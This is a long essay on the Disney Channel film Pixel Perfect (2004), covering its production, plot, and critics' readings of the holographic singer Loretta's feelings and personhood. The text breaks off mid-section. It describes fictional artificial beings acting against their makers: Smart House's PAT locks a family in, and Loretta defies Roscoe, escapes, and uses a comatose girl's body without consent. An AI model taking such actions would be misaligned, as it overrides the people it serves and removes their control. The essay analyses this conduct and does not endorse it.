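# Pixel Perfect (2004): Disney's film about a holographic pop star who wants to be real

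## The 2004 film: its makers, its story and how Loretta works

*Pixel Perfect* is an American science fiction comedy for children and teenagers that first aired on the Disney Channel on 16 January 2004. Its teenage main character, Roscoe, borrows his father's projection technology to build a singer out of light. He names her Loretta Modern and has her front the Zettabytes, his best friend Samantha's struggling rock band. The film calls Loretta a hologram, meaning a free-standing figure of light that walks, talks and sings by itself. On real stages, a "hologram" is usually a projected image that has no mind.

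Ricky Ullman, who now goes by Raviv, plays Roscoe. Leah Pipes plays Samantha, the human singer, and Spencer Redford plays Loretta. Some descriptions of the film swap the two women's roles, but D23's *Pixel Perfect (television)*, an entry from Disney's official fan club, lists them correctly. It also uses Disney's spelling of the band's name, Zettabytes, which other sources split into two words. A zettabyte is a unit of data equal to a billion trillion bytes.

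### A cable film and the people behind it

A Disney Channel Original Movie is a feature-length film that the channel commissions and premieres. By early 2004 these films were important to the channel. It carried no advertising, but its rating among children aged 2 to 11 had risen from 1.6 to 2.1 in a year, and an advertising buyer interviewed by TVWeek credited the series *Lizzie McGuire* and the Disney movies. The channel also liked to cast the same actors in several projects. Umstead's 2003 trade report *Disney Rocks Summer* quotes the channel executive Rich Ross on finding new projects for the same talent, partly to keep the actors loyal. *Pixel Perfect* fits this pattern. Redford had already played guest parts in *Even Stevens* and *That's So Raven*, Ullman became the lead of the series *Phil of the Future* later in 2004, and Lalaine from *Lizzie McGuire* sings one of the eight songs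 on the soundtrack.

Mark A.Z. Dippé, who directed the film, has a doctorate in computer graphics. He worked on the effects for *Jurassic Park* (1993) and first directed with the comic-book film *Spawn* (1997). Common Sense Media's reviewer, writing for parents, guesses that Dippé used *Pixel Perfect* to show off those skills, and rates the hologram effects and the long scenes inside the internet as its liveliest parts.

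The executive producer, Alan Sacks, had co-created the sitcom *Welcome Back, Kotter* and produced *Smart House* (1999), an earlier Disney Channel film about a computer that runs a family's home. He and Neal Shusterman, a young-adult novelist, devised the story of *Pixel Perfect*, and Shusterman wrote the script. AFI's *Pixel Perfect* credits both men as writers and Don Schain as producer.

Besides *Pixel Perfect*, Shusterman wrote two scripts for the children's horror series *Goosebumps*, from 1996 and 1997, and has a story credit on the film *Double Dragon* (1994), according to TCM's *Neal Shusterman*. The Tor.com author page, also titled *Neal Shusterman*, adds work on the series *Animorphs*. *The near-futurism of Disney Channel original movies*, a 2017 essay from The Verge reposted by The Verge Today, is therefore wrong, or at least badly worded, when it calls *Pixel Perfect* his only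 screenplay. The claim may refer only to feature-length scripts.

No review from 2004 and no interview with the makers seems to survive online, so the film's reception that year is known mainly from a short ratings report, Multichannel News' *Disney's Pixel Makes Ratings Perfect*. About 2.49 million households watched the premiere, a rating of 3.0, which tied it for second place among that day's basic-cable programmes. Among children aged 6 to 11 it came first, with some 1.84 million watching. (The report prints "households" here too, but for an age group the figure must mean viewers.) Roughly 62 per cent of those children were girls, as were 67 per cent of viewers aged 9 to 14. The channel was trying to attract boys at the time, in a push that a guest column on the fan site LaughingPlace.com, *State of the Disney Channel* (2004), dates to the previous autumn, but even with a boy inventor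 in the lead role, the film drew more girls than boys in these age groups.

In January 2001, the space comedy *Zenon: The Zequel* drew a 3.3 rating and 2.25 million households, then the largest household audience for the premiere of a Disney Channel original film, according to *Disney Channel Starts 2001 With Record Ratings for Tweens*. *Pixel Perfect* also did well, reaching more households than *Zenon* even though its rating, the percentage of homes with the channel that watched, was slightly lower. It could do so because more homes had the channel by then. The two films' figures imply about 68 million such homes in 2001 and 83 million in 2004.

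The January date in D23's entry was a Friday, which matches the Friday debut described in the Multichannel News ratings report. Walt Disney Records had released the soundtrack three days earlier. TheTVDB, a film and television database, wrongly lists a worldwide release on 13 November 2004, which was a Saturday.

Invented performers had appeared on screen before Loretta. In the cartoon series *Jem* (1985–1988), the owner of a record company becomes a rock star with the help of Synergy, a computer that projects a holographic disguise over her body. In *S1m0ne* (2002), Al Pacino plays a film director who casts a digital actress and lets the world believe she exists. Simone has no thoughts of her own, and he supplies her every word. Unlike Jem and Simone, Loretta performs without a human being behind her. She most resembles the program that runs the house in Sacks's own *Smart House*, which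 makes itself a holographic body and refuses to let the family leave.

### From the audition to the last concert

Samantha, usually called Sam, auditions with her bandmates Rachel and Cindy for a gig at the Earsplitter. The man in charge interrupts to say that Sam sings well but stands still, and that he wants dancing. She tries to dance but does it badly. Roscoe builds Loretta, a hologram, and sends her to the band's tryouts for a new singer, where she wins the place with a song and a gymnastics routine. Sam then trips and falls through Loretta.

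The band keeps Loretta anyway. She is a hit at a school dance, and Sam, though jealous, agrees to hide her from Roscoe's father, Xander, who would delete her. At the second concert Loretta's image begins to break up in front of the crowd, which goes quiet and then applauds. The novelty of a holographic singer makes the band famous. Loretta, who wants a human life, quarrels with Roscoe, escapes into the internet and emails herself to Sam's computer. When Roscoe comes looking for her, Sam tells him that she herself is the real one, and kisses him. When he does not respond, she hands Loretta over and leaves.

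Harshtone, the band's record company, now plans to make more holographic stars with Skygraph, the technology company where Xander works. Roscoe and his father object, and the companies take Loretta from them. A Harshtone employee, Daryl Fibbs, lets her choose whether to stay or leave. She goes back into the internet, and Fibbs quits.

With Loretta missing, Sam tries to take her place at the next concert, falls from the stage and goes into a coma. Loretta returns and enters Sam's brain through an EEG machine, which records the brain's electrical activity. She finds Sam deeply depressed and helps her recover. Sam's body wakes with Loretta in control. Loretta walks out into the rain, lightning strikes, and Sam regains consciousness without her. At the closing concert Sam sings about Loretta, an extra voice joins the chorus, and Roscoe, now Sam's boyfriend, sees Loretta in the lights.

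### How Loretta works

Roscoe invents very little of the underlying technology, which belongs to Skygraph. He tampers with it at home, and his first test is a holographic cat named Beta, after the software term for an unfinished version released to testers. Beta has to stay indoors, but she sees a birds' nest, jumps out of the window after it and loses her "pattern", the film's word for whatever holds the image together. Roscoe has to rework her program to restore it. *The Floating Head of Feminism* (Turner, 2018), a master's thesis on artificial women in film, gives the fullest account of these scenes.

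That short scene sets out most of the rules for Loretta. Going outside wrecks a hologram's image, but the program behind the image can survive, and its maker can repair it. A hologram may also act on an impulse against its instructions, as Loretta soon does. Roscoe warns her that "holograms cannot go outside", but she stretches a hand through his window towards a bird, and the left side of her body starts to lose its appearance of flesh. Beta's recovery and Loretta's partial loss suggest that the damage is gradual, although the fan-written encyclopedia entry All The Tropes' *Pixel Perfect* gives a harsher rule, in which open areas destroy a hologram completely.

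Roscoe creates Loretta by combining material from CDs, magazines and photographs of Sam. The Verge Today's essay lists the singers Michelle Branch and Victoria Beckham and advertisements for L'Oréal among his sources. Accounts differ over what he takes from Sam. Kotaku's *Pixel Perfect (2004)* mentions only her ears, while Turner lists her shoulders, eyes and hands, each making up four per cent of Loretta. Either way, Loretta is partly a copy of the girl she replaces as singer. Sam finds this out when she comes across the photographs of herself that Roscoe sorted through and sees that he has covered them with crosses and question marks.

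The finished Loretta can hold a conversation, make jokes, defy gravity and access the internet directly with her mind. She has no solid body, so Sam can fall through her.

Loretta also needs a "hologram storage cell" nearby to hold her image together. The cell is a metal capsule small enough for Roscoe to carry in his bag. In one slapstick scene, he and Sam go on a double date with Loretta and Max McAllister, the son of Xander's boss, because Roscoe wants to pass Loretta off as human. The cell drops out of his bag and drifts away from the table, and Loretta's error rate climbs. When Max asks to hold her hand, her feet melt into a puddle on the floor. When the talk turns to kissing, her lips spring off her face and an ear starts to pulse out of her hand. Her program keeps running, but her image distorts more as the cell gets farther away.

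Together, the cell and the outdoor rule make Loretta very dependent on Roscoe. The capsule can be taken outdoors, as Turner points out, but Loretta cannot step out of it there. She can appear in any room if someone carries her there and stays nearby.

Loretta can get around this on the internet, where she travels as a file and needs neither the capsule nor a projected body. Roscoe warns her that it is "like a tornado" and could shred her across a thousand servers. The film shows a search engine as a large man driving a flying truck, and servers as whirlpools. Loretta dives into a whirlpool despite the driver's warning, suffers deletions and corrupted data, and lands in a room that processes junk mail. Guard dogs mistake her for spam and chase her, but she escapes by attaching herself to an email addressed to Sam. The trip shows that she can leave Roscoe's house without his help.

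Her last move, into Sam's brain, is the least plausible as technology, and All The Tropes files it under "Hollywood Science". A real EEG picks up faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp and cannot send a program into the brain. In the film, Loretta can enter through the machine, but Roscoe explains that, unlike with a computer, she cannot get out the same way. Inside, she learns that Sam's brain has room for only one of them at a time. She never comes back through the machine, and her stay in Sam's body ends with the lightning.

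## Loretta's feelings, her will and her claim to be a person

Loretta spends most of *Pixel Perfect* wanting things that Roscoe did not build her to have. Disney's own descriptions make this central. D23 mentions her "quest to become an individual", and the Disney+ listing says she would rather be "real" than a superstar. But the same listing also treats her as Roscoe's property, since the suspense lies in whether he can "protect his hologram from falling into the wrong hands".

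The characters are just as divided. Common Sense Media's reviewer notes, in a list of questions for families, that some consider Loretta's feelings while others see her as an object. By the end, the film clearly sides with those who take her feelings seriously. It supports this view with a handful of scenes, some of which are much better evidence than others.

### From the window to the hospital

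Loretta's first conflict with Roscoe's rules is over birds. According to The Verge Today, she longs to go outside and touch them almost as soon as he has built her. Roscoe warns her, but she still reaches through the window to hold one in her palm. She may not have believed him.

In a 2020 review for The Michigan Daily, student critic Emma Chang writes that Loretta seems "as real as Sam or Roscoe" until her hand disintegrates, and that Loretta "isn't exactly a person". But the disintegrating hand shows only that Loretta has no flesh, which has no bearing on whether she wanted the bird.

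She also wants to feel rain on her skin. In *YMMV / Pixel Perfect*, a page for viewers' subjective reactions on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, a contributor recalls that Loretta keeps lamenting that she can't feel anything, even after Roscoe tries to explain feeling to her. This would defeat the film's case if it included emotion, but she may mean only touch, and someone with numb hands can still be miserable about them. The contributor takes the complaint to cover emotion too, because it makes Roscoe realise that she can never return his love. But according to the wiki's main page on the film, *Film / Pixel Perfect*, Loretta falls for Roscoe.

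Kotaku describes Loretta getting angry when she and Sam argue over whether she is real. She can also be cruel, at one point calling Sam "nothing but water and a few pounds of chemicals" and adding a jab about Sam's weight. The insult also helps Loretta's case. If Sam can have feelings although she is made of water and chemicals, then being made of light and code doesn't rule out feelings for Loretta, though this doesn't show that she has any.

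Michelle Lulic's 2016 Bustle piece, *Watching The DCOM 'Pixel Perfect' As An Adult*, picks out the lessons Sam gives Loretta about doing your own homework and knowing what it is like to fail. In Sam's view, being perfect from the start keeps Loretta from being human. By that standard, Loretta comes closer to being human as the story goes on. Her image breaks up in front of a crowd, Roscoe disappoints her, and she barely survives the internet.

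Later, when Roscoe comes to Sam's house looking for Loretta and asks what "real" means, Sam answers that she herself is real and has always been there. By then she is talking about love and loyalty rather than what Loretta is made of.

Loretta asks Roscoe two different questions about what he wants from her. The first is "Why am I never good enough for you?" A machine that Roscoe had designed to please him might well ask this, and he did want her to please him. When Sam apologises for not being "agreeable 24/7 like Loretta", Roscoe answers, "So am I." Loretta asks the second question in an argument about her independence. Roscoe tells her that she is already everything he wanted her to be, and she replies, as Turner quotes her, "What about what I wanted to be?" This question is harder to explain as a product of Roscoe's design.

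She then escapes into the internet and, as Turner notices, goes next to Sam's computer rather than Roscoe's. She trusts Sam, the rival she has insulted, more than the boy who made her.

The executives at Harshtone want holographic stars without individual personalities. Roscoe, who had resisted Loretta's independence at home, now defends it, telling them that she is more than a program and has thoughts, feelings and a will of her own. But it is Daryl Fibbs who helps her. According to TV Tropes, he does so because he started out as a singer and signed away all his legal rights in return for success. He decides that every performer, holograms included, should have a choice. Common Sense Media's reviewer complains that all the film's changes of heart come out of the blue, though Fibbs's past does give him a motive.

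Loretta argues her case at greatest length inside Sam's mind, which appears as a dark place with cracking pavement and a storm approaching. She tells Sam that Sam gets "to be the dreamer", while she only gets to be the dream. She hates that everyone thinks she is perfect. "If I'm so perfect," she asks, "why do I feel so limited?" The question helps Sam see how little perfection is worth. The darkness clears, and Loretta wakes in Sam's body and walks out into the rain.

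### Feeling, wanting and being owed a choice

The claims that Loretta feels, that she has a will of her own and that the companies owe her a choice each need their own evidence, because one could be true while another is false. When Roscoe pleads for her, he treats all three as one, with the choice following from her feelings and will. TV Tropes is just as quick to combine them, calling her proof that anyone with thoughts and feelings is a person, "even if they're just made out of light".

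Loretta has feelings, in the sense that matters here, if some experiences are good or bad for her, a capacity philosophers call sentience. Her anger at Sam, her hurt over Roscoe and her sense of being limited are all evidence that she has it. Her delight in the rain, which TV Tropes ranks among her happiest moments, is much weaker evidence than it seems, because she enjoys the rain with Sam's skin, nerves and brain. The scene may show that Loretta's personality can have feelings when it runs on a human brain, but it can't show that the hologram ever had any.

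The double date is no better as evidence of feelings. Loretta's storage cell is drifting away from the table at the time, which is enough to explain her melting feet and runaway lips. They need not be signs of embarrassment, even though they go wrong just as Max brings up holding hands and kissing.

For Loretta, having a will means pursuing her own goals, including ones her maker opposes. The evidence that she does is that she reaches for the bird, leaves Roscoe's house, turns down Harshtone and comes back for Sam. A will doesn't have to come with feelings. A chess program will give up its queen to win a game, and nobody supposes that it feels the loss. Feelings can also exist without much of a will, as in a newborn baby, who can suffer but can't weigh up a decision.

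The claim that Loretta is owed a choice is a moral one, so a scene can't establish it in the way it can show her losing her temper. The claim needs a principle to connect it to the facts, and Fibbs's principle is that people should not put a performer to work without the performer's agreement. To apply it to Loretta, he needs to believe that she can understand an offer and accept or refuse it, but he doesn't strictly need to know whether she suffers.

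Feeling alone would support a different, more modest demand. If Beta, the holographic cat, can suffer, Roscoe should not torment her, but it would make no sense for Fibbs to ask her whether she wanted to stay with the record company. His question is appropriate for Loretta because she has a will.

The choice he gives her is also poor. She can work for a company that wants to strip holograms of their personalities or return to a network that nearly destroyed her. Fibbs cannot give her what she has been asking for since the scene with the birds, which is to go outside.

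### The trouble with borrowed words

Roscoe built Loretta from recordings, magazines and photographs of people. Pop songs are full of longing, jealousy and the fear of not being good enough, so a machine that recombined them well would complain about not being good enough whether or not it felt hurt. Loretta's complaints seem more likely to be borrowed because she can't write a song without taking pieces from other people's. The band's song "Nothing's Wrong With Me" has a line about dancing barefoot in the rain. TV Tropes treats it as foreshadowing, but Loretta could just as well have got her own wish for rain from the song.

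The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this difficulty the "gaming problem" in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). When a crab nurses a wound, its behaviour gives a biologist some evidence of pain, because the crab can't have learned it from descriptions of pain. A chatbot's training data contains many such descriptions, including the signs by which people recognise pain, and its makers have trained it to talk as people do. It could therefore show those signs without feeling anything. Birch argues that what such systems say about themselves can neither prove nor rule out that they have feelings.

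Birch proposes looking beyond what a system says for what he calls deep computational markers, features of its internal organisation that a serious theory of consciousness connects with experience. One theory, for example, ties consciousness to a "global workspace" that makes information available to many separate processes at once. Roscoe works on Loretta's program himself, so he could look for these markers, but he never does.

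Another philosopher, Susan Schneider, suggests in *Artificial You* (2019) testing a machine that has had no access to what humans say about consciousness. If it came up with ideas about an inner life by itself, its words would be stronger evidence that it was conscious. Loretta could never take that test, because she is made from human performances and her mind is connected directly to the internet.

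Her actions look like better evidence than her words, especially when she has something to lose. Biologists apply a similar idea to animals. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave a type of shell they disliked than a type they preferred. A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seemed to be weighing the shock against the value of the shell. Loretta seems to make a similar trade-off when Roscoe warns her that the internet could shred her and she decides that getting away from him is worth the risk.

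But Beta the cat jumped out of the window too. Turner takes the leap to show that the cat is sentient, at least in some capacity, and driven by an instinct to hunt. The scene also supports the opposite conclusion, because a good enough copy of a cat would chase birds without feeling anything. Loretta then reaches for the same kind of bird through the same kind of window. A good copy of a teenage pop star might likewise resent the boy who manages her and run away from home, so when Loretta defies Roscoe's instructions, she may only be following the material he made her from.

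Her return to the hospital is much harder to explain in this way. By then she has escaped from Roscoe and the record company, and nobody has ordered her back. She enters the brain of a girl she has fought with for most of the film, through a machine that offers no way out. TV Tropes lists this as a heroic sacrifice. Beta, who only chases what she wants, does nothing like it. The scene is the best evidence in the film that Loretta has a will of her own, because she acts on a plan and puts someone else's interests first. It is weaker evidence that she has feelings, because a machine could have learned the pattern of sacrifice from songs and stories.

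Viewers may still find it almost impossible to doubt Loretta's feelings, partly because a human actress, Spencer Redford, plays her. When Loretta looks hurt, the audience sees a hurt expression on a real face. TV Tropes is more cautious in one place, describing her as capable of "emulating/having emotions". The wording is apt because nothing in the story lets Roscoe or the audience determine which of the two she is doing.

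AI companies now have to decide how people may treat their products without being able to choose between those words either. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users in rare, extreme cases, while saying that it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argued in an essay the same month that work on the welfare of AI models is premature and dangerous, because it encourages people to believe that AIs are conscious and to demand rights for them. Roscoe's speech to the executives makes that kind of demand. Anthropic's measure does much less than Fibbs does, since it lets a model leave an abusive user, in case the model can suffer, but does not let it give up the job.

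### Rain, lightning and the guardian angel

Loretta gets a human body only because Sam is in no condition to use it. Accounts differ on what she intends. TV Tropes calls the takeover unintentional, because there is room for only one of them, and says that Loretta accepts that Roscoe does not love her and decides to leave after a bit of fun in the rain. The Verge Today says she takes control of Sam's body and forces it outside. Turner offers a darker reading, in which Loretta would rather face the most violent death a hologram can have than go on being Roscoe's perfect creation.

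If TV Tropes is right, the ending treats Loretta more fully as a person than Roscoe's speech did. He argued that others had duties towards her because she had feelings and a will. In Sam's body, she recognises that she has duties too, because the body belongs to Sam however badly Loretta wants it. She can choose to give it up, whereas someone would have to remove an object.

Loretta does not always treat others well, however. She takes Sam, who has just come out of a coma, for a walk in a thunderstorm. For about a minute, she uses Sam without asking, much as Harshtone wanted to use Loretta. The film doesn't address this, perhaps because the rain makes Loretta so happy.

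The lightning is very convenient for the plot. Loretta may have decided to leave, but she has no obvious way to do it, and the bolt does it for her. It also spares Roscoe and the band a terrible decision, because if she had refused to go, they would have had to choose between two people with one body. If she had left safely and become a hologram again, they would have faced the more ordinary problems of who carries her storage cell, whether she gets paid, and what happens when she wants to leave the band. These questions come up once people accept that someone like Loretta is a person, and her death means nobody has to answer them.

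Even Loretta's death is uncertain. TV Tropes objects that a hologram is only an avatar, so damage to the image should leave the program's data intact. Beta's return supports this, since Roscoe got her back by reworking her program. He doesn't try this with Loretta, perhaps because she moved her only copy into Sam's brain, but the film never mentions a backup. If Roscoe had kept one from before the hospital, it would have no memory of the rain or of giving up Sam's body, and he would have to ask whether it was Loretta at all. The film skips that question, although it matters a great deal to a story about whether she is an individual.

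The film accepts Loretta's claim to be a person but avoids showing what her life as one would be like. At the closing concert Roscoe, who according to Turner is the only one to see her, calls her the band's guardian angel. She is back with the group he built her to serve, and no dialogue establishes whether she wants to be there. She does get her minute of rain, but she ends the film much as Roscoe had described her earlier, when he compared her to lightning, hard to catch in a picture but still there.

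## How critics have read the film, 2016 to 2025

Critics disagree about Roscoe more than about anything else in *Pixel Perfect*. A reviewer for the entertainment site The Young Folks, who had a childhood crush on the actor, finds him "clueless and loveable", while Common Sense Media's calls him "near-sociopathic". Their views of him affect how they see Loretta, who spends the film, and perhaps her afterlife, in a role he designed.

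Several of these critics first saw the film as children. When they returned to it as adults, they tended to compare Loretta with the machines people were talking about at the time.

### The singer who was already good enough

Lulic, in a 2016 article for Bustle, calls the film "one giant metaphor" for the unreasonable standards that the media set for women. Loretta is beautiful, talented and dependent on Roscoe, but she is a hologram, and Sam, a real girl, can't get him to notice her. Lulic also asks why Sam, who was clearly talented enough, couldn't have stayed on as lead singer.

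The audition supports this reading. The man in charge complains about Sam's dancing, and Roscoe could have found her a dance teacher. Instead he builds a holographic girl who is blonde, blue-eyed and, according to The Verge Today, 120 pounds, though the complaint had nothing to do with looks.

The metaphor fits Loretta less well. If she stands for an impossible standard, it is odd that she hates being one. Lulic wonders whether Loretta thinks for herself or has a soul, but drops the subject with "This is craziness."

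### Bottling perfection

The Verge Today's essay, first published in March 2017, focuses more on Roscoe, the boy who sets the standard. He tells Loretta, "I'm here to bottle perfection," and the essay reads such lines as a parody of technology companies' press events. It describes the person behind the machine as a little boy who wants the world to be nicer to him and doesn't much care about saving it. That reading is plausible for 2004, when Apple's product launches were already famous. But Roscoe had been studying L'Oréal's advertisements, and the line would suit a perfume advertisement just as well.

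According to the essay, Siri and Alexa are women who coo and please because men like Roscoe build them. The film came out before Apple released Siri in 2011 and Amazon released Alexa in 2014, so the essay claims only that it previews this criticism. The comparison fits the woman Roscoe wanted better than the Loretta he got, who insults his best friend, ignores his warnings and eventually walks out on him.

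For her 2018 thesis, Turner questioned the Siri on her own phone. When she asked what it was, it replied that it didn't like talking about itself. When she asked whether it thought it had control, it made a pun about Descartes. She wonders whether such a reply shows any control of Siri's own or only what Apple put there. The second seems far more likely, since a polite joke that closes the subject is useful to Apple. By contrast, Loretta's complaint that nobody asked what she wanted to be is of no use to Roscoe.

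### The statue and the outcast

Turner's Marshall University thesis gives the film its most detailed reading. She remembers watching Disney Channel films as a "How-To Guide" for making herself desirable to boys. The Young Folks' reviewer thinks *Pixel Perfect* instead taught girls to accept themselves. Turner also objects that the film tells a girl's story through a boy. She recalls an announcer introducing it as the film in which Ricky Ullman from *Phil of the Future* plays a computer whiz. She dates this to the premiere, but that series began later in 2004, so the announcement must have come from a repeat.

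Turner's reading starts from the Pygmalion story. In the best-known version, by the Roman poet Ovid, the sculptor Pygmalion carves his ideal woman out of ivory and falls in love with her, and the goddess Venus brings her to life. Roscoe likewise assembles Loretta from the features he likes best and becomes infatuated with her. Turner could also have used Ovid's detail that Pygmalion starts carving because the faults of real women disgust him, since Roscoe marks photographs of a real girl with crosses.

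Turner wrongly compares the lightning that strikes Loretta to Zeus taking back the statue. In Ovid, the statue marries Pygmalion and has a child, and nobody takes her back. Loretta is closer to Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* (1913), who leaves the professor after he trains her to speak like a duchess.

Turner's other main idea is the "abject", which she takes from *Powers of Horror* by the philosopher and psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva. According to Kristeva, people keep up a sense of themselves as clean, separate beings by rejecting whatever reminds them that bodies leak and decay, such as blood, waste and, at the extreme, a corpse. These things are abject, and they disturb people because they blur the line between what is part of the self and what isn't. People don't mind the saliva in their own mouths, for example, but few would drink a glass of it.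 They can never reject the abject for good, because they can't get rid of their bodies.

Turner extends this from bodies to behaviour. She argues that the men in these films want to keep defiance and self-interest for themselves, so they find a female machine that shows the same qualities monstrous. Roscoe's behaviour is some good evidence for this. He tampers with his father's secret technology without permission, and the film treats him as a clever boy with initiative. Yet when Loretta wants some independence, he tries to talk her out of it.

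Turner reads the storage cell as both Loretta's home and her cage, and the double date as showing what happens when she gets away from it. Turner says the flawless body existed only in Roscoe's mind and that, as the capsule drifts off, Loretta "rejects her built-in body parts". "Rejects" gives her too much credit, since she doesn't choose to fall apart, but the filmmakers did choose to make it happen just as Max gets romantic. Lulic describes Max as a rich boy with power over Roscoe who cares only about Loretta's looks, so he watches the only thing he wants from her fall apart. As Turner says, the scene ties her perfect body to what boys want from it, though it plays the disgust for laughs.

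Turner connects the lightning to a passage in which Kristeva describes the rejected thing returning in a flash, as part of a "veiled infinity". Loretta also disappears in a flash and then returns as the band's guardian angel. The film's rules count against Turner's darker idea that Loretta is seeking her own death. She could have destroyed herself at any time by going outdoors as a hologram, so she didn't need Sam's body to die. When she finally walks into the rain, she is in a human body, which rain can't hurt.

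The theory also adapts too easily, since it is hard to think of an ending it wouldn't have fitted. When Loretta melts or picks up computer viruses, Turner calls her abject because she is unclean. When Loretta becomes an angel, Turner admits that the figure is extremely clean but still likens it to the abject, because it appears only when somebody is in a dark place.

The bigger problem is that Turner doesn't discuss the record company or the choice Daryl Fibbs gives Loretta. She also says Loretta enters the hospital machine to control Sam's body, whereas All The Tropes says Loretta goes in to wake Sam from the coma. The Verge Today makes the rescue central, arguing that Roscoe is no longer the hero by then because Loretta has to save Sam's life. Turner's conclusion that female machines "destroy rather than fulfill desires" poorly describes Loretta, who helps a rival recover.

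Her reading therefore fits Loretta's creation, confinement and escape, but not the hospital. An idea in Turner's chapter on *Smart House* fits that part better. There she borrows the figure of the mother who proves her goodness by sacrificing herself from the film historian Jeanine Basinger. Loretta isn't a mother, but she gives up her existence so that Roscoe and Sam can be together, and then watches over them. A feminist critic could reasonably object to that ending without calling Loretta a monster.

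### Beside *Smart House* and *Her*

Turner compares Loretta with two other artificial women. One is PAT, the system that runs a family's computerised home in *Smart House*. Thirteen-year-old Ben doesn't want his widowed father to start dating Sara, who designed the house, so he reprograms PAT to act as his mother. PAT gives herself the holographic body of a 1950s housewife, decides that the outside world is too dangerous and locks the family in. She lets them go after Ben tells her that she can never be his mother because he can't feel her touch. Sara then restores PAT's original personality, and at the end of the film PAT appears on a screen in the kitchen.

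The artificial woman in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is an operating system with a voice and no body. She happens to share the name Samantha with the human singer in *Pixel Perfect*. Her owner is Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's love letters for a living. Samantha wants a body so much that she arranges for a woman, Isabella, to stand in for her with Theodore, but he can't go through with it. Later she decides that she is better off without a body. She tells Theodore that she also loves 641 others, then leaves with the other operating systems for a place beyond the physical world.

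Turner finds the same pattern in all three films. A man or boy wants a woman made to order, she develops a will of her own, he realises that he can't own her, and she disappears from the physical world. The first half of this pattern fits the films well. Even in *Smart House*, where PAT's inventor is a woman, PAT becomes dangerous only after a boy has tried to program an ideal mother. The Verge Today gives the inventor more weight and concludes that the film expresses the opposite fear, of women who build female monsters they can't control.

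The second half of the pattern is weaker, because the three endings differ in who makes the decision. Sara resets PAT, while Samantha leaves because she has outgrown Theodore. Loretta falls between the two, since she may have decided to go, but a bolt of lightning removes her. She is also the only one of the three who feels anything with human skin. Isabella agreed to lend her body to Samantha, but Sam couldn't consent because she was in a coma when Loretta entered her body.

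### Photographs, phone calls and lonely dinners

Critics fault Roscoe mainly for three things he does to Sam, and the photographs of her count most against him. The Verge Today mentions rude notes on them as well as the crosses, so Roscoe had in effect graded his best friend's body without asking her.

Roscoe wishes during a quarrel that Sam could be "agreeable 24/7." People say things they don't mean in quarrels, but this wish matches the hologram he had already built. The Young Folks, in a fond account of him, says his main issue is wanting a gorgeous, bubbly girl who is never moody. The Verge Today says Sam bothers him simply because she doesn't love everything he says, and compares him to the "nice guy" who expects girls to defer to him because he is gentle and clever.

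The phone calls are much weaker evidence that Roscoe is controlling. Common Sense Media's reviewer lists them under his "controlling behavior" and objects that the film brushes them aside, which may sound as if he monitors whom Sam talks to. Lulic explains that he screens a call Sam makes to him, and compares this to ignoring a text message. She finds the scene funny because Sam and Loretta are both so outraged when they find out. Roscoe is unkind to neglect Sam, but he isn't controlling her by screening her call.

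He has far more control over Loretta. Turner notes that he can cut off her internet session whenever he wants, and it is his idea to pass her off as human on the double date. Some of his restrictions do protect her, since the outdoors and the internet are as dangerous as he says. His worst failing towards her is thinking that he doesn't need to consider what she wants as long as he keeps her safe.

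The film itself criticizes Roscoe's perfectionism through his father, Xander. In a line that Kotaku highlights, Xander warns him from experience that the more he looks for "that kind of perfection in people", "the more meals you will eat alone." According to All The Tropes, Xander always tells Roscoe to improve whatever he makes, even after Roscoe creates Loretta, and the film implies that Roscoe's mother left Xander. The Young Folks says that Roscoe realizes he is turning into his father, which he never wanted.

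Xander's advice is good, but it addresses only the harm perfectionism does to the perfectionist. He suggests that Roscoe should stop because otherwise he will be lonely. The plot gives stronger reasons to object to Roscoe's project than his father does. By the end, trying to match Loretta on stage has put Sam in a coma, and Loretta has found being perfect so limiting that she would rather be almost anyone else.

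### A hidden gem or a mean-spirited film

In The Michigan Daily, Chang gives the film four stars and calls it a "hidden gem" that packs its social criticism into an hour and a half. Kotaku credits it with a depth rare in Disney Channel films, though it describes the film as being, at its core, about love and the appeal of human imperfection. Common Sense Media's reviewer finds it "mean-spirited and judgmental", with muddled messages and no affection for anyone but Roscoe.

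The two sides mostly judge different things. Chang and Kotaku admire the questions the film raises about fame and artificial minds. Common Sense Media's reviewer objects to how the characters treat one another, but grants that the film ends with the right messages.

The film seems fond of Loretta, since it gives her the rescue and the walk in the rain, but it also has plenty of meanness. Lulic, who loves the film, notices that Sam and Loretta "do not hold back" when they insult each other.

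Critics who complain that the changes of heart come from nowhere are right about Roscoe and Sam. Roscoe doesn't respond when Sam kisses him, yet he is her boyfriend by the closing concert. None of these critics mentions an apology for the photographs, and The Verge Today also dislikes his redemption. The film prepares better for his change of mind about Loretta, because Harshtone's plan for obedient holographic stars is a larger version of Roscoe's own, and he objects once he sees somebody else carrying it out. There is some preparation for Loretta's kindness to Sam too, since Loretta had already fled to Sam's computer when she needed help.

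Common Sense Media's page, last updated in September 2025, ends with questions for families. They include whether children liked Roscoe and how he controlled the people around him, and whether artificial intelligence "needs to be treated kindly". The reviewer doesn't answer the question about AI, and the review's complaints about Roscoe's behaviour all concern Sam. Still, nine years after Lulic laughed off the question of Loretta's feelings, a website for parents was suggesting that families discuss a version of it.

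## Replacing human performers, from the film to 2026

Critics who object to how Roscoe treats Sam mostly mean the photographs and the quarrels, but he also causes her to lose a job. Over the course of *Pixel Perfect*, a machine takes over the most visible part of Sam's work, and the film shows how this happens clearly enough for viewers to see which parts of it the film presents as a problem.

### How Sam loses the microphone

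The reasons given for Sam's failure have little to do with music. The man who runs the audition complains only about Sam's dancing. D23 says more broadly that the band lacks "the right image", and Chang says it lacks the "It" factor. Chang also sees a tension in Disney questioning this idea of fame, since its own channel's stars owe their success to a specific image.

Roscoe could have met the complaint with a holographic dancer beside Sam, but he builds a singer. Sam may have accepted by the tryouts that somebody would take over from her, though she seems to learn that Loretta is a hologram only by falling through her. Sam stays in the band but loses her place at the front of the stage. Bergado recalls in *Why we're still fools for the golden age of Disney* that Loretta spins and does backflips off the drum kit at the school dance.

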